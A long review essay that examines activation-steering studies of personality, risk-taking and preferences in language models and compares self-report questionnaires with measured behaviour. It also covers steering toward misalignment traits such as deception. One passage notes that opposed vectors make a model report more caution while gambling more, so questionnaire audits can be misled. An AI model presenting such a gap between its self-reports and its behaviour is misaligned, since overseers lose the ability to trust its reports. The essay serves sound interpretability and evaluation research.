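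They also show that two activations can have a high cosine without sharing the target behaviour. They compared activations from a full prompt, whose instructions and examples called for the behaviour, with activations from its last lines alone, which did not call for it. The average cosine was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. Most of the similarity in Gemma and Qwen evidently came from the question, chat formatting and half-finished sentence that both versions contained. In Gemma, subtracting the last-line activations from the full-prompt activations left remainders with a cosine of 0.24 to the full-prompt activations, but vectors averaged from these remainders raised the success rate from 0.29 to 0.86.

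## Personality: questionnaire answers and open-ended writing

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* tested steering vectors on personality questionnaires, in which a model chooses descriptions of itself, and on ordinary writing, which shows how it behaves when it isn't asked about its personality. The vectors changed the model's questionnaire answers but had no obvious effect on its prose. Other researchers have steered personality in prose with apparent success, so the difference needs explaining.

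### Vectors fitted to questionnaire scores

The study uses the Big Five, the broad personality dimensions psychologists use most: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain every rating. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as the character's description. The researchers then told the model to respond consistently with a description, asked it ten everyday questions and recorded its activations.

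Contrastive activation addition would subtract the average for low scorers from the average for high scorers. This study fitted a line instead. For each trait and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s, which gave a vector a, and used least squares to find the weights w and constant b in

s ≈ w · a + b

The weights w then served as the steering vector. A good fit is almost guaranteed, because w has 8,192 adjustable numbers, while ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals. A test on new prompts containing personality adjectives gives better evidence. The vectors cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high end of each trait from those they associate with the low end.

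A vector that detects a trait well may still be a poor way to change it. Suppose one number in the activations is the trait plus some noise, T + n, and another is the noise alone, n. Subtracting the second from the first recovers T exactly, so the best weights for detecting the trait are (1, −1). But increasing the trait would change only the first number, so the difference between high and low scorers is (1, 0). If the model's prose depended on the sum of the two numbers, adding (1, 0) would change it but adding (1, −1) would not. Averaging over characters with the same score reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it where few characters share a score.

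### Choosing five statements

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten statements, five extraverted ("I am the life of the party") and five introverted ("I keep in the background"), and asked it to choose the five that best fitted its persona. With the best vector, the choices moved from introverted to extraverted as the steering strength increased, and never moved back.

The paper describes five of these statements as familiar, because they come from the questionnaire behind the vectors, and five as new. But its list of items shows six familiar statements, two extraverted and four introverted. These alone could produce nearly the whole effect. Suppose a positive dose made the model choose both familiar extraverted statements and avoid the four familiar introverted ones. Its other three choices would have to come from the four new statements, three of which are extraverted. At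 least four of its five choices would then be extraverted, however it responded to the new wording. A negative dose would likewise give at least four introverted choices. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether the vector works beyond the original questionnaire, and it covers only one of the five traits.

The steering effect disappeared when the system prompt described an extraverted character. The model kept choosing extraverted statements at every dose, even the negative doses meant to make it less extraverted. Only the negative doses are informative, because the model had little room to become more extraverted at positive ones.

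The researchers infer that instructions in the prompt dominate changes to the activations. But the comparison was uneven, because they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while the description filled many positions that the model could attend to at every step of its answer. A vector added throughout the answer might have had a larger effect.

### Answers that nobody scored

The open-ended test included prompts to name the primary colours, reply to an unhappy customer, and describe a difficult decision. The researchers inspected the steered answers and saw "minimal response". They did not score the answers, so the result has no effect size or margin of error.

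The paper prints one answer to the difficult-decision question at each of five doses. At the two negative doses, one narrator makes peace with an angry friend and the other advises a boss against a doubtful project. Without steering, the narrator moves to another city for a job. At 0.25, a writer chattily explains leaving "this amazing guy" behind for a big project, and at 0.5 a musician considers taking a steady job to support the family. Five answers at the same dose might also differ this much. If steering raised extraversion by half the standard deviation of ordinary answers, a steered answer would look more extraverted than an unsteered one only 64 per cent of the time, so a reader could easily miss the shift with one answer per dose.

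The paper also reports that responses degraded into gibberish beyond 0.4, yet these samples, at −0.5 and 0.5, are perfectly readable. The dose may therefore have had little effect of any kind on them.

The researchers suggest two other explanations. Personality may appear only subtly in answers about hypothetical situations, or the situation may override the vector, as the character description did. Other examples in the paper weigh against the first explanation and give the second some support. When the prompt contained one of Tony Soprano's self-descriptions, Llama 8B named the primary colours and added, "Now, can we focus on something that actually matters?" Readers can apparently spot a personality even in the answer to a factual question. The replies to the unhappy customer were more alike, mostly apologies and offers to help, so that situation seems to restrict what the model writes.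 But the descriptions also imitate Soprano's way of speaking, so these answers may partly reflect his voice, which is easier to copy than a trait.

### Personality in judged prose

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak scored free text from Llama 3.1 8B while steering it towards 50 behaviours. They adapted a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025), where Chen and colleagues had applied it to traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". For each behaviour, five prompts elicit it and five elicit its opposite or something neutral. Each prompt is paired with 20 questions, and the vector is the mean difference in layer 15 activations between the two sets of prompts. GPT-4.1 then graded the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance. For comparison, it also graded the same model's answers when it was given a role in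 the prompt instead of being steered.

| Behaviours | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering scored highest on personality traits, where it slightly outscored prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering works better for dispositions, which affect how a model speaks, than for identities that require knowledge. However, the score of 90.8 is hard to interpret as a steering effect because the steered model was compared with a prompted model rather than an unsteered one. A chat assistant that is already agreeable and conscientious could score well on those traits without any vector.

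Steering also made the writing worse. Averaged over all 50 behaviours, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Bas and Novak don't report these figures separately for personality. An answer that ignored the question and wrote enthusiastically about parties could score high on extraversion, and they warn that the judge may have rewarded caricature. Their dose experiment also fits poorly with the table, because in it archetypes reached higher trait scores than personality traits did, and the personality scores started falling at smaller doses.

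### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in steering strength could explain some of the conflict. The Big Five researchers capped the strength at the point where text began to break down, but the average coherence in Bas and Novak's study suggests that many of their answers were past that point. Bas and Novak may therefore have measured a large effect in damaged text, while the Big Five study may have missed a small effect in readable text.

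The text used to build the vectors may also matter. The vector that worked best on the statements came from activations averaged over the whole prompt, including the character's self-description. These descriptions began as explanations of questionnaire answers. Soprano's, for instance, mentions often being "at the center of social gatherings". A vector built from them may represent describing oneself as sociable, which is what a model needs to recognise "I am the life of the party" as a good fit. Sociable people seldom write that they are sociable, so the same vector might have little effect on open-ended writing.

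Activations recorded while the model writes in character might capture the behaviour itself. Following Chen and colleagues, the Big Five researchers also built vectors from the generated answers. These vectors produced more gradual shifts on the statements but were less reliable. The researchers don't label the printed prose with the vector that produced it. If they chose the vector by its performance on the statements, they may have passed over the one better suited to writing.

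This explanation is uncertain because Bas and Novak describe running prompts and questions through the model but don't say that they recorded activations during its answers. Their vectors may also have come from prompts. If so, the two studies would not differ in whether they used descriptions or responses, and the fitting method or the place where the vector was added would be a more likely cause. The Big Five researchers restricted their vector to one position, but Bas and Novak don't describe doing so.

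An experiment on one model could separate these possibilities. Researchers would build extraversion vectors from prompts and from answers, using both regression and mean difference, and add each vector either at the last prompt token or at every generated token. For each combination, they would raise the steering strength until coherence fell by the same small amount, then test the model on new statements and have judges grade its prose without knowing the strength. If the source text is the cause, vectors from answers should work better in prose and vectors from prompts on statements, wherever they are added. If position is the cause, both kinds should begin to affect prose when added at every generated token. If mean-difference vectors work better at both positions, that would suggest the regression is the cause.

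### Do the measures agree without steering?

Questionnaires and prose may also measure different things even in an unsteered model. The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) covered 12 aspects of chatbot behaviour, including hedging and needless refusal, rather than human personality traits. In 240 direct items, a model rated how well a statement described it, for example that it gives more background than the user asked for. In 60 scenario items, it chose one of four possible replies to a user.

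The mean correlation between the direct and scenario scores across models was −0.067, so models that described themselves as wordy did not generally tend to choose the wordier replies. The scenario scores are probably noisy because each aspect had only five scenarios, but only severe noise would hide strong agreement. If the reliabilities of the two scores were 0.9 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.3.

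Self-ratings did little better at predicting prose. Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of the models' open-ended answers on five broader factors drawn from the direct items. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). People and LLM judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.51, so the prose contained differences that observers could detect. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

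An LLM judge may be an unreliable check on a steered questionnaire. Across 25 models, self-ratings of responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user) correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' grades but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that judges and self-reports may share a bias. If they do, a vector that raised both scores might seem to work in both formats when human readers would notice little change.

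In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared how questionnaires and reply probabilities ranked the traits within each of eight models. They used 104 real user queries, each with five written replies that human raters had linked to personality traits and values, and treated the probability a model assigned to each reply as a sign of what it would tend to write. Two versions of a Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.77. The mean correlation between the longer version and the reply probabilities was only 0.26, with individual models ranging from −0.50 to 0.90. A single model's correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five traits, so the average matters more than the extremes.

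The wording of questionnaires may explain part of the gap. Models could usually tell which trait a questionnaire item measured but almost never which one a reply represented. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote the longer questionnaire to make the traits less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The traits then explained 24 per cent of the variation in item scores, down from 49 per cent. Much of a model's consistency on the original questionnaire apparently came from recognising what each item was about. A steering vector could work through the same cues, making a model endorse items that sound extraverted without making it write like an extravert.

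The human raters' own questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they felt were closest to their own thinking, so the two measures have something in common in people. The weak agreement between them in language models is therefore not simply a result of comparing unrelated tests.

### Between models and within one model

When two measures of a trait disagree before steering, a vector may change only one of them because the other fails to detect a change in the trait, or because the one that changed is faulty. So a change in only one measure doesn't by itself show that the vector is at fault.

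But we can't infer from correlations between models how steering will change one model's scores. Suppose a model's questionnaire score is T + q and its prose score is T + f, where T is the trait and q and f are the model's habits in each format. If q and f are unrelated and each has nine times the variance of T, the scores correlate across models at 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, close to what Contreras found for self-ratings and human ratings. A vector that raised only T in one model would still raise both scores by the same amount. Low agreement between models is therefore compatible with the effect carrying over fully, and equally compatible with it not carrying over at all, as would happen if the prose score didn't depend on T.

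In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature (the randomness of word choice), random seed and system prompt in each of 11 models, then correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour across about 54 conditions. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, even the best Big Five traits averaged correlations of no more than 0.07 with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking in a card game. In people, too, broad traits predict single behaviours weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.20, so expectations for Big Five vectors on gambling tasks should be modest.

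Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. When the model answered the questions in one conversation and did the task in another, the correlation fell to 0.53 for honesty and disappeared for sycophancy (−0.07). Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the sycophancy correlation within a single conversation to priming, since the model's answers were still in its context during the task. Pooled over tasks, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive link across separate conversations.

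Even these correlations don't predict the result of steering. Changing the random seed or temperature probably changes a model's personality very little, and a trait that hardly varies can't produce a correlation between two measures, even if both depend strongly on it. A better test would change the trait deliberately.

Persona prompts have so far changed models' self-descriptions more successfully than their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each model 30 character descriptions, which generally made its self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a right-wing person, and compared the shifts in their values with group differences in a European survey. The shifts resembled the human differences on a 40-item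 values questionnaire, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.60, but the mean was −0.03 for the reply probabilities, which changed without consistently following the human pattern. The experiment covered values rather than the Big Five, and it scored fixed replies, whereas a steering study would grade free writing. Still, it shows that an intervention within one model can shift its questionnaire answers as expected without shifting its likely replies the same way.

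The Big Five study could have used a prompt as a control for its open-ended test. If telling the model to be extraverted raised the judge's extraversion scores and the vector did not, the test would be sensitive enough, and the problem would be the vector or how the researchers added it. If neither changed the scores, the problem would more likely be the test questions or the judge.

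## Risk-taking: questionnaires and gambling tasks

Correlations between questionnaires and behaviour in unsteered models don't show what would happen if a researcher changed the trait itself. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by steering risk-taking, adding the same vectors while a model filled in questionnaires and while it decided how much risk to take in two gambling games. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers changed the questionnaire answers but not the gambling, while vectors built from the models' own gambling decisions changed the gambling but not the questionnaire answers.

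### Two games and two questionnaires

The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which earlier experiments had also steered, and two newer models, Ministral 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards from a set of 32, knowing how many are loss cards, how much each safe card earns and how much a loss card costs. Turning over a loss card ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns a little more money, but the player loses that money if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. The researchers used the version of each game in which the player decides in advance how many cards to turn over or pumps to make.

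The models never actually played. The researchers read the probability that a model gave to each permitted number k at the point where it would answer, and computed

task score = log P(k > half the maximum) − log P(k ≤ half the maximum)

A model that gives a 20 per cent probability to turning more than 16 cards scores ln(0.20/0.80), or −1.39.

The first questionnaire, the BFI-44, measures the Big Five with 44 statements such as "is talkative", none of which mentions risk. The researchers calculated a risk score from it using a profile from a study of people, in which risk-takers were more extraverted and open than others, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The second, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as bungee jumping or betting a day's income at the races. The researchers scored both questionnaires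 by the log-odds of high ratings against low ones, ignoring the midpoint.

### Nine methods from four sources

The nine methods differ mainly in what supplies the contrast between risk-seeking and risk-averse activations.

| Source | Methods | The contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or intentions to take risks in the game, against orders or intentions to avoid them |
| Own choices | 2 | Rounds of the game in which the model would go far, against rounds in which it would stop early |
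| Risk descriptions | 3 | People who gamble or seek thrills, against cautious people, with no mention of the game |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Outgoing, careless and calm people, for example, against reserved, careful and anxious ones, with no mention of risk |

The own-choice vectors need no text about risk. For the card game, the researchers showed the model many boards with different numbers of loss cards and different stakes, and calculated how many cards it would turn on average:

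E[k] = Σ k × P(k)

They then compared activations on the boards with high and low E[k] in two ways, by taking the mean difference and by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They made separate versions of the own-choice and instruction vectors for each game.

They added every vector at all token positions and set the unit of dose by the spread of activations, which they measured separately for each game and questionnaire. Each vector's direction was the same everywhere, but the same dose could push activations further in some tasks than in others. This may have favoured the own-choice vectors in the games. Those vectors point along differences between boards, so activations in the games probably vary more along them than along most other directions, which would make the push larger.

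### Effects in units of random directions

Kocielnik and colleagues added each vector and subtracted it, and called the difference between the two scores its swing. They did the same with eight random directions in each model, and expressed every swing in control standard deviations:

effect = swing / standard deviation of the random directions' swings

Some models are easier to push than others, and the division corrects for this. On the card game, the real vectors' swings were spread ten times as widely in Qwen as in Ministral, but random vectors also moved Qwen much more. After the division, the largest spread among the four models was only 1.9 times the smallest.

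An effect counted if it was more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. The threshold comes from the t distribution for eight observations. About one random direction in a hundred would land that far from the average on either side, so chance alone should produce almost no hits among 40 results. The researchers chose this over a test against zero because they averaged each vector's results over 20 variations of wording, layers and system prompt, and a test against zero would then have flagged shifts of a fraction of a card.

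The correction fails on DOSPERT, where the models that random vectors moved most were not the ones that real vectors moved most. Dividing made the models' results differ more. The researchers advise treating DOSPERT effects pooled over models as the weakest in the study.

### What carried over

Each cell in the next table shows the result for one method in one model on one game. The methods that use task instructions or the model's own choices are scored on the same game those instructions or choices came from.

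| Source | Games: cells past the threshold | Games: median effect | Questionnaires: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

On the questionnaires, the two kinds of personal description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 cells, and the instructions passed it in 24 of 32. Only the instructions changed results on both the questionnaires and the gambling tasks with any regularity.

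Own-choice vectors kept only 7 per cent of their effect (interval 3 to 13) even when moved from one game to the other. The mean-difference vector from the balloon game changed the log-odds by 1.63 in that game, which multiplies the odds by five, but by only 0.03 in the card game. The mean-difference vector from the card game changed them by 0.85 in its own game and 0.12 in the balloon game. In both games the model answers with a number and is rewarded for the same boldness, so these vectors change something narrower than a willingness to gamble.

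Some individual questionnaire results differ from the medians. In Ministral, the mean-difference vector from the card game moved the BFI-44 score by 6.5 control standard deviations and DOSPERT by 15, both towards risk. In Llama, the same method moved DOSPERT by 4.3 away from risk. Gambling and self-description may therefore be linked in one model and not in another.

The personal descriptions also did not reliably carry over between questionnaires. The thrill-seeking vector and one of the two Big Five vectors pushed the BFI-44 towards risk in every model, but in Qwen and OLMo they left DOSPERT nearly unchanged or pushed it towards caution. A Big Five questionnaire is also not a demanding test of a Big Five vector, since both cover the same traits. The BFI-44 score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with risk. The vector built from bold and cautious personas raised all five traits,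 including conscientiousness, which the risk profile counts as caution.

### Larger doses and written prompts

To test whether the descriptions had little effect on the games because the dose was too weak, the researchers raised it in steps from 0.5 to 8 for most of the methods, comparing each step with random vectors at the same dose. The descriptions' average effect on the games stayed between 0.0 and 1.3. A few individual cells passed the threshold at doses of 2 and above, but not consistently. Qwen became more cautious in the card game under vectors meant to make it bolder, while several models took more risks with the balloon. The own-choice method's effect on the games peaked at 108 and then fell, because many answers had reached the lowest or highest permitted number. Its effect on the questionnaires stayed at about 2 to 3.

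The researchers also put the texts behind the vectors into the system prompt. This moved the models a median of 11 times as far as steering did at the standard dose. They summarised each method by its behavioural share, b / (|b| + |s|), where b is the change in the games and s the change in the questionnaires, both in log-odds. The median share was 0.51 for the instructions and 0.15 for the descriptions. The researchers conclude that the gap does not depend on steering being weak, since descriptions mostly change self-report even at full strength.

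A share of 0.15 still means that the written descriptions changed the games about a sixth as much as the questionnaires. When the same descriptions acted through vectors, the share was only 0.04. At the highest dose, the thrill-seeking vector had 21 per cent of its prompt's effect on self-report but only 7 per cent of its effect on the games. So a written description seems to affect gambling a little, and the mean-difference vector appears to lose more of that effect than of the effect on self-description.

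### A trait or a large number

The task instructions seem to provide what a trait vector should, an effect on both words and actions. But one of them orders the model to turn as many cards as possible, which may simply favour large numbers. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve "shortcut" directions from contrasts that resemble the instructions or the questionnaires on the surface. Among them were:

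- orders to turn many cards or few, or to make many pumps or few
- orders to choose a large or a small number, given before everyday questions such as how many copies to print
- statements that someone counted 47 books or 2
- statements about 12 cards or 12 boxes, in which the number stays the same
- a rating scale against plain prose, and agreement with questionnaire items against disagreement

The shortcuts were strong steering vectors. The order to turn many cards moved the card-game score by 2.9 log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the command to take maximum risks. The order to make many pumps moved the balloon-game score by 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the risk command. In all four models, the risk command was more similar to the order to turn many cards than to the other kind of task instruction, a stated intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy.

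The researchers then removed the shortcuts from each steering vector by keeping only the part at right angles to all of them, and added what remained to the model. Gao and colleagues had separated out the letter directions in a similar way. On the games, the instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect (interval 18 to 47), while the own-choice vectors kept 74 per cent. On the questionnaires, every family of vectors that had an effect kept about 65 per cent of it.

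The 32 per cent is an average that gives more weight to precisely measured cells. Dividing the average effect after removal by the average effect before it gives 14 per cent, because the vectors with the largest effects lost the most. On either calculation, the remaining effect is small. At every dose from 0.5 to 8, the cleaned instruction vectors moved the games by 1.1 to 2.2 control standard deviations, which is within the range of random directions. Their effect on the questionnaires stayed well above that range.

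Removing the directions about quantity caused most of the loss. Removing the rating-scale direction or the one that changed only the objects being counted caused no loss for the instructions, so editing the vector was not enough by itself to produce it.

According to one of the paper's summaries, removing the part of an instruction vector that lay along the shortcuts shortened the vector by 5 per cent and reduced its effect by 59 per cent. The removed part was larger than the 5 per cent suggests. It was at right angles to the remainder, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length was √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, of the original vector's.

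### When a control contains the trait

Removing a shortcut can also remove part of the trait. In a game with loss cards, a player takes risks by turning many cards. A model told to turn many cards may represent the danger as well as the number of cards, and subtracting the direction for that instruction would then remove both.

A two-number example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the first number stands for risk-taking, the second stands for large quantities, and the game's score is their sum. An instruction vector (1, 1) then scores 2, half of it from risk-taking. If the shortcut direction contains only quantity, (0, 1), removing it leaves (1, 0), which scores 1, or 50 per cent of the original. But if the shortcut is (0.5, 1), because telling the model to turn many cards also suggests some risk, removing it leaves (0.4, −0.2), which scores 0.2, or 10 per cent. The second result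 would look like proof of a shortcut, even though half of the original effect came from risk-taking.

The authors accept that quantity cues may express part of the intended policy in the game. They also argue that their list of shortcuts is bound to be incomplete and that any they missed would make the surviving effect look too large, so the gap between self-report and behaviour is, "if anything, understated". This argument covers shortcuts they failed to remove, but not the possibility that removing quantity cues also removed part of the intended policy.

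Two other results reduce that second worry. The same removal weakened the own-choice vectors' effect by only about a quarter, so the procedure doesn't delete everything that affects choices in the games. And removing only the directions built from numerals still reduced the instructions' effect to 58 per cent. Numerals should be less connected to the game's risk than an order to turn many cards, although the researchers read one of these directions at the card game's decision point. At least some of the effect therefore seems to come from quantity alone, but it is uncertain how much of the rest was risk-taking.

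### Separate vectors and shared processing

Kocielnik and colleagues used the same subtraction to test whether the vectors' effects on the games and the questionnaires depend on a shared component. After they removed everything the instruction vectors shared with the vectors that move the other measure, the instruction vectors kept 97 per cent of their effect on the games and 102 per cent of their effect on the questionnaires. The own-choice vectors kept 92 per cent of their effect on the games. The effect on one measure therefore depends little on the extracted directions that move the other.

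This is better evidence than the low cosines between the two groups of vectors, since a small shared part can produce much of the effect. But it covers only the shared parts that the researchers extracted. In tests of five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that perturbations at right angles to one another could have equivalent effects on behaviour. An own-choice vector might likewise contain an unextracted component that acts on self-report, and subtracting the known components would not remove it. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that their projections have the same limit.

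The questionnaire vectors have more in common with one another. When other families of vectors that shift questionnaire answers were removed one at a time, the risk descriptions kept 72 per cent of their effect on average and the Big Five profiles kept 76 per cent. When all of those families were removed together, the risk descriptions kept 7 per cent and the Big Five profiles 33 per cent. Vectors from other sources, including personality profiles that never mention risk, can evidently produce most of the risk descriptions' effect on self-report.

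A second kind of removal leaves the vector intact and edits the model's hidden states, which are its activations at every layer and token position. This tests whether the effect depends on a direction that appears later in the network, even if the added vector doesn't contain it. For example, layer 15 might turn a vector u, added at layer 10, into w, which raises the chance of a high rating. Deleting w from the hidden states would then block the effect entirely, even if u is at right angles to w and so has no w component to remove.

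The next table gives the share of the effect that survived when the researchers removed the directions of other families that move the same measure:

| Source and measure | Removed from the vector | Removed from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, games | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, games | 92% | 40% |
| Risk descriptions, questionnaires | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles, questionnaires | 76% | 32% |

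Editing the hidden states weakened the steering effects more in every row. These effects seem to start along fairly separate directions and then pass through some of the same processing before the model answers.

That processing may be unrelated to risk, since all four measures require the models to turn whatever they represent into a number. Removing the twelve shortcut directions from the hidden states eliminated steering's effect on the questionnaire answers, while removing twelve random directions left the effect intact. But removing the shortcut directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted how the models produce ratings.

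Another check supports the same conclusion. Deleting the instruction directions from the hidden states reduced the descriptions' effect on self-report by 58 to 77 per cent. Yet the changes that the description vectors caused inside the model barely overlapped with those directions. The paper describes this as a shared route rather than shared content.

### Moving the measures together or apart

If separate vectors move the games and the questionnaires, adding one of each should move both, and it did. When both vectors pointed towards risk or both towards caution, the two measures moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. When the vectors opposed each other, the measures moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model could report more caution while gambling more, or the reverse. Without steering, the two measures agreed about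 as often as chance would predict.

The result rules out a single direction controlling both measures, because opposing pushes would then partly cancel and the measures would still move together. The measures were easier to separate in Qwen, where opposed pushes worked as often as aligned ones, than in Ministral, where they worked 29 percentage points less often. They were harder to separate with the own-choice vectors that moved self-report a little on their own, so the two measures seem weakly coupled.

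The percentages count only the direction of each change, so a slight shift in a questionnaire counts as much as a large one. They also don't show that a combined vector creates a coherent disposition, since it could move questionnaire answers and behaviour together even if the two were unrelated. The result in which they moved in opposite directions matters more to anyone who audits models with questionnaires, because questionnaire answers can improve while the behaviour gets worse.

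### How much behaviour the games contain

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that self-report and behaviour depend on largely separate directions. But they measure behaviour by the probability the model gives to a number, rather than by letting it act freely. The model receives no feedback, loses nothing and never has to decide whether to continue after a good or bad round. The score also distinguishes only between choices above and below half the maximum. If steering moved a model's usual choice from four cards to eight, the score would reflect this only to the extent that choices above 16 also became more likely.

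Reading probabilities makes the result exact and repeatable, and the paper notes that it is a standard way to give surveys to language models. The permitted answers received 98 per cent of the probability in the card game and practically all of it on the questionnaires, but only 4 per cent in the balloon game, where the models seldom reply with a bare number. The balloon score therefore ignores the other 96 per cent. The paper argues that the 4 per cent is stable across doses and doesn't affect comparisons within that game. That holds for comparing vectors, but a model that wrote a full reply might choose a different number of pumps. The paper also accepts that single decisions don't cover longer tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

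The own-choice vectors have a further problem, because they come from the same game, decision point and numeric format as the score they change. An effect of 42 under those conditions resembles the large effects of lettered vectors on lettered questions. Results from the instruction vectors partly address this concern. Those vectors were also read at the decision point, but they lost most of their effect on the games once the shortcuts were gone, so the reading position alone doesn't produce a strong vector. A general preference for large numbers is also unlikely to explain the effect, since it should have carried over to the other game.

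The difference between the boards is a more likely explanation. A player who turns ten of the 32 cards has a 69 per cent chance of avoiding a loss if the board has one loss card, but only a 31 per cent chance if it has three. Turning just three cards on the second board gives a 74 per cent chance, so someone who turns ten cards on the first board and three on the second is taking a similar risk on both. To the extent that the models responded to such odds, the boards with high and low E[k] differ in how dangerous the game is rather than in how willing the model is to take risks. The vector could then represent "this board is safe", which would make the model turn more cards, have little effect in a game without cards and leave its self-description unchanged. None of the twelve shortcuts could remove this signal, because the researchers deliberately kept odds and rewards out of the ones built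 for the games.

If so, the study has not found a vector for risk-taking behaviour in general. The difference between self-description and behaviour would then only partly explain the gap between questionnaires and games, because the two games are also nearly independent of each other. People show a similar pattern. According to the study, their self-reports of risk-taking agree across questionnaires, while gambling tasks correlate only weakly with one another and with self-reports. A vector for a broad disposition might therefore have little effect on either game even if it worked perfectly.

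The study covers one trait in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The authors defend this scope by saying that a single trait allowed them to examine it in depth, and that steering requires access to activations, which the developers of frontier models don't provide. Risk-taking is also a hard case, and they chose it partly because earlier work on language models had repeatedly failed to connect self-reported risk-taking with behaviour.

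### Choice vectors that reached self-report

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make Gemma 3 12B always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in a variety of invented scenarios. The training data did not identify either option as risky or safe. With the vector added, the model also described itself as risky or safe when asked, a transfer that the own-choice vectors lacked. On this test, vectors did at least as well as fine-tuning the model on the same choices.

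Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning results of this kind and suggest that training may strengthen a link between self-report and behaviour that is weak in the original model. Wang and colleagues' result suggests a different explanation. They trained a vector without changing the model's weights, so the link must already have been there. They hypothesize that the model has a general representation of risk that many later computations use, and that training the vector finds it.

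Several differences could explain why the own-choice vectors missed it. Wang and colleagues' scenarios varied in subject, and their training rewarded one option over another within the same scenario, so the odds on offer could not be confounded with the attitude. They also used gradient descent to find a vector that works, instead of comparing two sets of activations. Finally, they tested the vector by asking the model directly whether it was risky or safe. A vector could do well on such a question just by making words about caution more likely, and one vector they recovered from a model fine-tuned on safe choices did have "cautious" and "cautions" among its top tokens. Adding the trained vector during the BFI-44, DOSPERT and the two games would show which difference matters.

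Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also started from a model's own choices between gambles. They had Gemma 2 9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, each time replacing the rejected gamble with a new one, and used the choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred each gamble. They fitted vectors to predict those preferences from the model's activations. The vectors shifted the model's choices between gambles and also its ratings of how risky 150 real activities are, on a scale from 1 to 7. A vector built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on the choices.

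This is weaker evidence of carry-over than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each layer and picked the best layer for each measure, which was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. Both vectors came from the same preferences, but no single fixed vector passed both tests. The ratings also measure perceived danger, and a model could rate bungee jumping as less dangerous without becoming any more willing to take risks.

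## Preferences and bets: choices, ratings and numeric answers

A model can express a preference by choosing between two options, rating one of them or naming a number, such as the size of a bet. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews evidence of apparent inconsistencies between people's choices and the values they state. In one steering study of language models, a vector built from choices between tasks controlled later choices. In another, a vector separated two kinds of financial outcome well but hardly changed the model's bets.

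### A vector fitted to choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it chose. From many such choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, using a model in which

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a task with a utility one unit higher wins 84 per cent of the time. They then recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. They fitted a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict each task's utility from these activations, and used the regression's weights as the preference vector.

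To steer a choice, they added the vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other:

words of task A: h becomes h + c·n·w

words of task B: h becomes h − c·n·w

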